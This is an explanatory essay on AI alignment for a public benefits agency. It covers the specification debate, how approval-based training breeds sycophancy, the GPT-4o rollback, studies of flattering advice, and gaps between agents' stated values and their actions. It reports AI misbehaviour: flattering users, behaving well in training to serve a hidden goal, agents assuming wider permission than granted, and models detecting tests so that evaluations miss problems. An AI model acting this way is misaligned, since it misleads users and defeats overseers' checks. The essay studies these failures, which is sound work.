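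Barnett also argued that MIRI's researchers had expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares described how Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett concluded that the researchers should now think alignment somewhat easier than they had, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people.

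Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about the difficulty of getting human values into an AI's preferences, and had never doubted that an advanced AI could predict what people want. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because it gives developers more to get wrong when they try to instil them. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if anyone could build the machine, but it is impossible for other reasons.

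Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs. Training will correct an AI whose false beliefs about economics lead to bad predictions, but an AI that doesn't care about poor families may still predict prices perfectly well. One critic objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected good behaviour to serve that goal, which would leave developers nothing to penalise. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same difficulty with people, because their behaviour can fit opposite goals.

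Another of Barnett's critics compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger with the same question, which nobody would call progress on alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model can judge thousands of outcomes in the time a phone call takes. But a model that judges ordinary cases well may be unreliable when another system optimizes for its approval. Suppose a model correctly rejects 99 percent of bad replies. A system that searches 10,000 bad replies for ones the model accepts will find about 100. The harder the system searches, the more the outcome depends on the model's mistakes. Barnett accepts that a human-level specification could go wrong in this way if a system pursued it to extremes.

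### What each side would accept as evidence

Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He asked his critics to name a moral judgement that people can make and models would still be unable to make by 2028. If models failed such a test, he would be wrong about specification. So far, models' good performance on clear moral cases supports him, but renaming the options can change a model's verdict, which makes that performance less impressive.

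His critics don't think success on such tests shows much. One recalled predicting in about 2021 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him. Soares suggested another test, though he thought it only loosely relevant. Developers would train a model only on text written by 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. He would be somewhat impressed if the model worked out for itself that people should specify the machine's goals indirectly, for example as whatever they would want after careful thought.

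Several of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them. The question is fair because the claim concerns the model's internal workings, which researchers only partly understand. It is also hard to argue with a critic who names no observation that would change their mind.

Barnett seems to be right that machines taking every instruction literally are now a much smaller worry. But his critics are right that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how a system will act. An agency could learn more by giving a model an incentive to act against the values it can describe and observing what it does. Developers have in effect already done this by training models on people's approval.

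### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose the woman writes that she doesn't think she needs to report her brother's money. One reply agrees with her, and another explains that cash gifts normally count as income. Raters comparing the two may not know the rule, and agreement is pleasant to read, so suppose they choose the agreeable reply 55 percent of the time.

The reward model therefore learns to score the agreeable reply higher, by the logarithm of 55/45 or about 0.2. Training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the idealised version of this method, the odds that it writes the agreeable reply become

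new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / τ)

Here Δr is the difference between the two scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the model was initially equally likely to write either reply and τ is 0.1, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model now agrees with the woman 88 percent of the time, although the raters preferred agreement only slightly.

This process doesn't require the model to misunderstand the rule. It may still answer correctly when someone asks neutrally whether cash gifts count. Better comprehension could even make the flattery worse, because a model has to work out what users hope to hear to flatter them.

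The assumption about raters is the weak point in this account, but some evidence supports that assumption. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

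OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the ratings may only partly explain the sycophancy.

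OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The new version did well on automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Because users' approval was part of both the training target and the test, the test shared the bias it needed to detect. An agency that used satisfaction ratings both to train a chatbot and to evaluate it would have the same problem.

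OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company's written guidelines, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

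### What flattering advice does to people

The effects of flattery on users are harder to measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

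That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had not sided with the writer, so a model could disagree with the forum only by being kinder to the writer. But they got similar results when they compared the models with other people's judgements. The models, tested between March and August 2025, were a mixed group that included GPT-5 and a small version of Llama 3, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

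The researchers then varied the advice at random in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. Two experiments used written disputes. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of flattering advice, compared with critical advice | Written disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
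| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, these percentages correspond to about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI thought less of it than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

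These experiments don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The researchers had instructed the alternative chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people who felt unfairly blamed and apologised more than they should have. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conversations, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they made peace. Still, people clearly preferred the advice that agreed with them, and a model trained on approval would learn that preference.

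### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic searched about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many conversations probably offer little occasion for flattery, so the rate may be higher when a user badly wants a particular answer.

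Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The company had changed the training data for such guidance, and the newer model was less sycophantic in other areas too. Anthropic measured its own models and has since released newer ones, but the result suggests that developers can substantially reduce sycophancy by changing what they train a model to do.

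A model can also overcorrect and keep its answer when it should change it. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that a loan from her brother counts as income. If she replies that her caseworker told her loans don't count, it should accept the correction. But if it tells her that cash gifts count and she replies that her sister said they don't, it should keep its answer. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested seven assistants on whether they accepted correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones. Assistants that readily changed their answers were not necessarily good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

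The choice of test also affects which models look sycophantic. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that measures whether models give in when users dispute their facts, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model, but a benchmark that measures whether models protect users' self-image ranked it as the least. An agency would have to test for the kind of sycophancy that could hurt its claimants, which is probably agreeing with their mistakes about the rules.

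### What models say they value and what they do

Public bodies are beginning to plan for agents, which carry out tasks such as filling in forms. An agent's actions might not match the values it expresses in conversation. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated settings. Each task brings two values into conflict without mentioning them. Another language model reads a record of the agent's actions and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on behaviours that would show each value. The weighted scores add up to a total, apparently out of 10.

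The researchers gave four models the same conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed clearly different priorities in the two formats. The paper also includes a theorem, but it proves only that the priorities can differ and doesn't help predict by how much.

Distraction, rather than weak motivation, may explain some of this gap. A multiple-choice question draws attention to the conflict, while an agent busy with a form may not notice that privacy is at stake. However, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Hua Shen and colleagues, describes mismatches between the values that models endorsed and the actions they picked from written options. Distraction probably isn't the whole explanation, because those models had no task to carry out.

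The agents' priorities were surprisingly similar across the 14 models. Ten models ranked loyalty to family first or second among 14 everyday values, and all 14 ranked privacy in the bottom three. An agent with these priorities might give the agency the brother's name just because the form has a space for it. But the rankings also depend on the tasks. If protecting privacy often meant leaving a task unfinished, privacy's low rank may mostly show that agents try to finish their tasks.

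An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model, which gives it tools and manages its steps. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four such systems and compared each model's highest and lowest scores for each value. The scores differed by more than 1 point in 74 percent of cases and by more than 2 points in 26 percent. Chance would produce some difference even if the software had no effect, but the same software sometimes moved two models' scores in opposite directions. OpenAI's Codex made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded (from 5.96 to 3.29) and Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded (from 4.18 to 7.67). An agency therefore can't rely on a test of the model alone, or assume that a contractor's software will have the same effect on the next model.

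### Principles written in ordinary language

Developers try to close these gaps partly by writing down how a model should behave, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents rely on the model understanding them, so they would have been useless to the programs that MIRI's researchers had in mind in 2007. A principle against needless questions works only if the model can tell which questions are needless. If Claude misreads a principle when it criticises its own replies in training, it can learn the misreading.

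Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027, so its effects are unknown.

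A ranking like Microsoft's determines which consideration takes priority, but the model still has to recognise when two considerations conflict. Suppose an agent can't submit the woman's form without her brother's address, which she doesn't want to give, and it could enter her own address instead. The draft gives a clear answer only if the model recognises that this would be a workaround. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, which should help in cases nobody foresaw but makes the model's behaviour harder to predict.

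*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues, tested how models handle gaps and conflicts in such documents by giving 12 models requests that forced them to choose between two legitimate principles. The models behaved very differently in more than 70,000 cases. Where they disagreed strongly, a principle often contradicted another or had more than one reasonable interpretation. However, the models came from four developers with different aims, so they would sometimes have disagreed even if every document had been clear. An agency could cheaply test its draft instructions the same way, by giving them to several models and looking closely at the questions on which the models disagree.

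Dong and colleagues tested whether agents follow a written order of priorities. They gave three models a ranking of five moral values, such as care and fairness, that was very different from the models' usual ranking. When the ranking was in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place, compared with one for a random order. When the researchers put it in a "skill", a set of instructions built into the surrounding software, the average rose to 3.7. That figure uses the best software for each model, so it somewhat overstates the typical result. But it suggests that how developers deliver a principle can matter as much as its wording.

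According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone intended. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models often suspect they are being tested, so tests before release may miss problems.

### Which failures better models would fix

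Better language models would reduce some failures of deployed AI but leave others largely unchanged. The table groups examples from a benefits service by the change that would help most.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a message | Treating rent paid to a landlord as a cash gift | Better comprehension |
| Overlooking a missing fact | Stating a general rule without asking which state she lives in | Better comprehension, and training to ask |
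| Misjudging what one person wants | Assuming she won't mind the agency phoning her brother | Better evidence about values, mainly from asking her |
| Measuring the wrong thing | Treating long conversations as a sign of satisfaction | Better evidence about values |
| Weak motivation | Agreeing that she needn't report the money | Different training rewards, and tests of conduct |
| Conflict between people | Deciding whether to mention the landlord rule | A fair way to decide |
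| An operator with other interests | Hiding the landlord rule to save money | Published instructions and outside audits |

An auditor can often identify the kind of failure by asking the model separately what the woman's message means, what she would probably want, and what a good reply would contain. If the model gets the meaning wrong, it needs better comprehension. If it understands the message but misjudges what she wants, somebody needs to ask her. If it answers all three questions correctly and still sends a bad reply, the cause is probably its training or its instructions.

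Models should misunderstand language less as they improve, without much effort from the agencies that use them. Improvement may be slower in languages with little text online, and even a better model can't find a rule that the agency never published.

Better evidence about values has to come from people, and it matters when they are asked. A rating right after a conversation shows whether the woman liked the answer. If the agency asked her again six months later, she would know whether the answer had led to a demand for repayment. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. An agency can do this more easily than most companies because it can compare its chatbot's answers with what later happened to the claim. Better evidence would also help with feeds like Twitter's, whose ranking algorithm favoured political posts that readers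 said they didn't want, but only if the company accepted some loss of engagement.

Weak motivation comes from what developers reward, and Anthropic's results suggest that developers can improve it, though they may not always want to. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces probably won't solve the problem, since people prefer and return to models that agree with them. They suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. A benefits agency has less reason to want its users to keep coming back, but it could create a similar incentive by setting targets for user satisfaction.

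Conflicts between people remain no matter how well a system models each person. A model could help by explaining the options clearly to claimants and taxpayers, but it can't make the resulting decision legitimate.

The last kind of failure could get worse as models improve. If an operator tells a weak model to keep quiet about the landlord rule, the model may mention it by mistake. A more capable model would probably follow the instruction every time, and answer the woman's other questions so well that she had no reason to look elsewhere.
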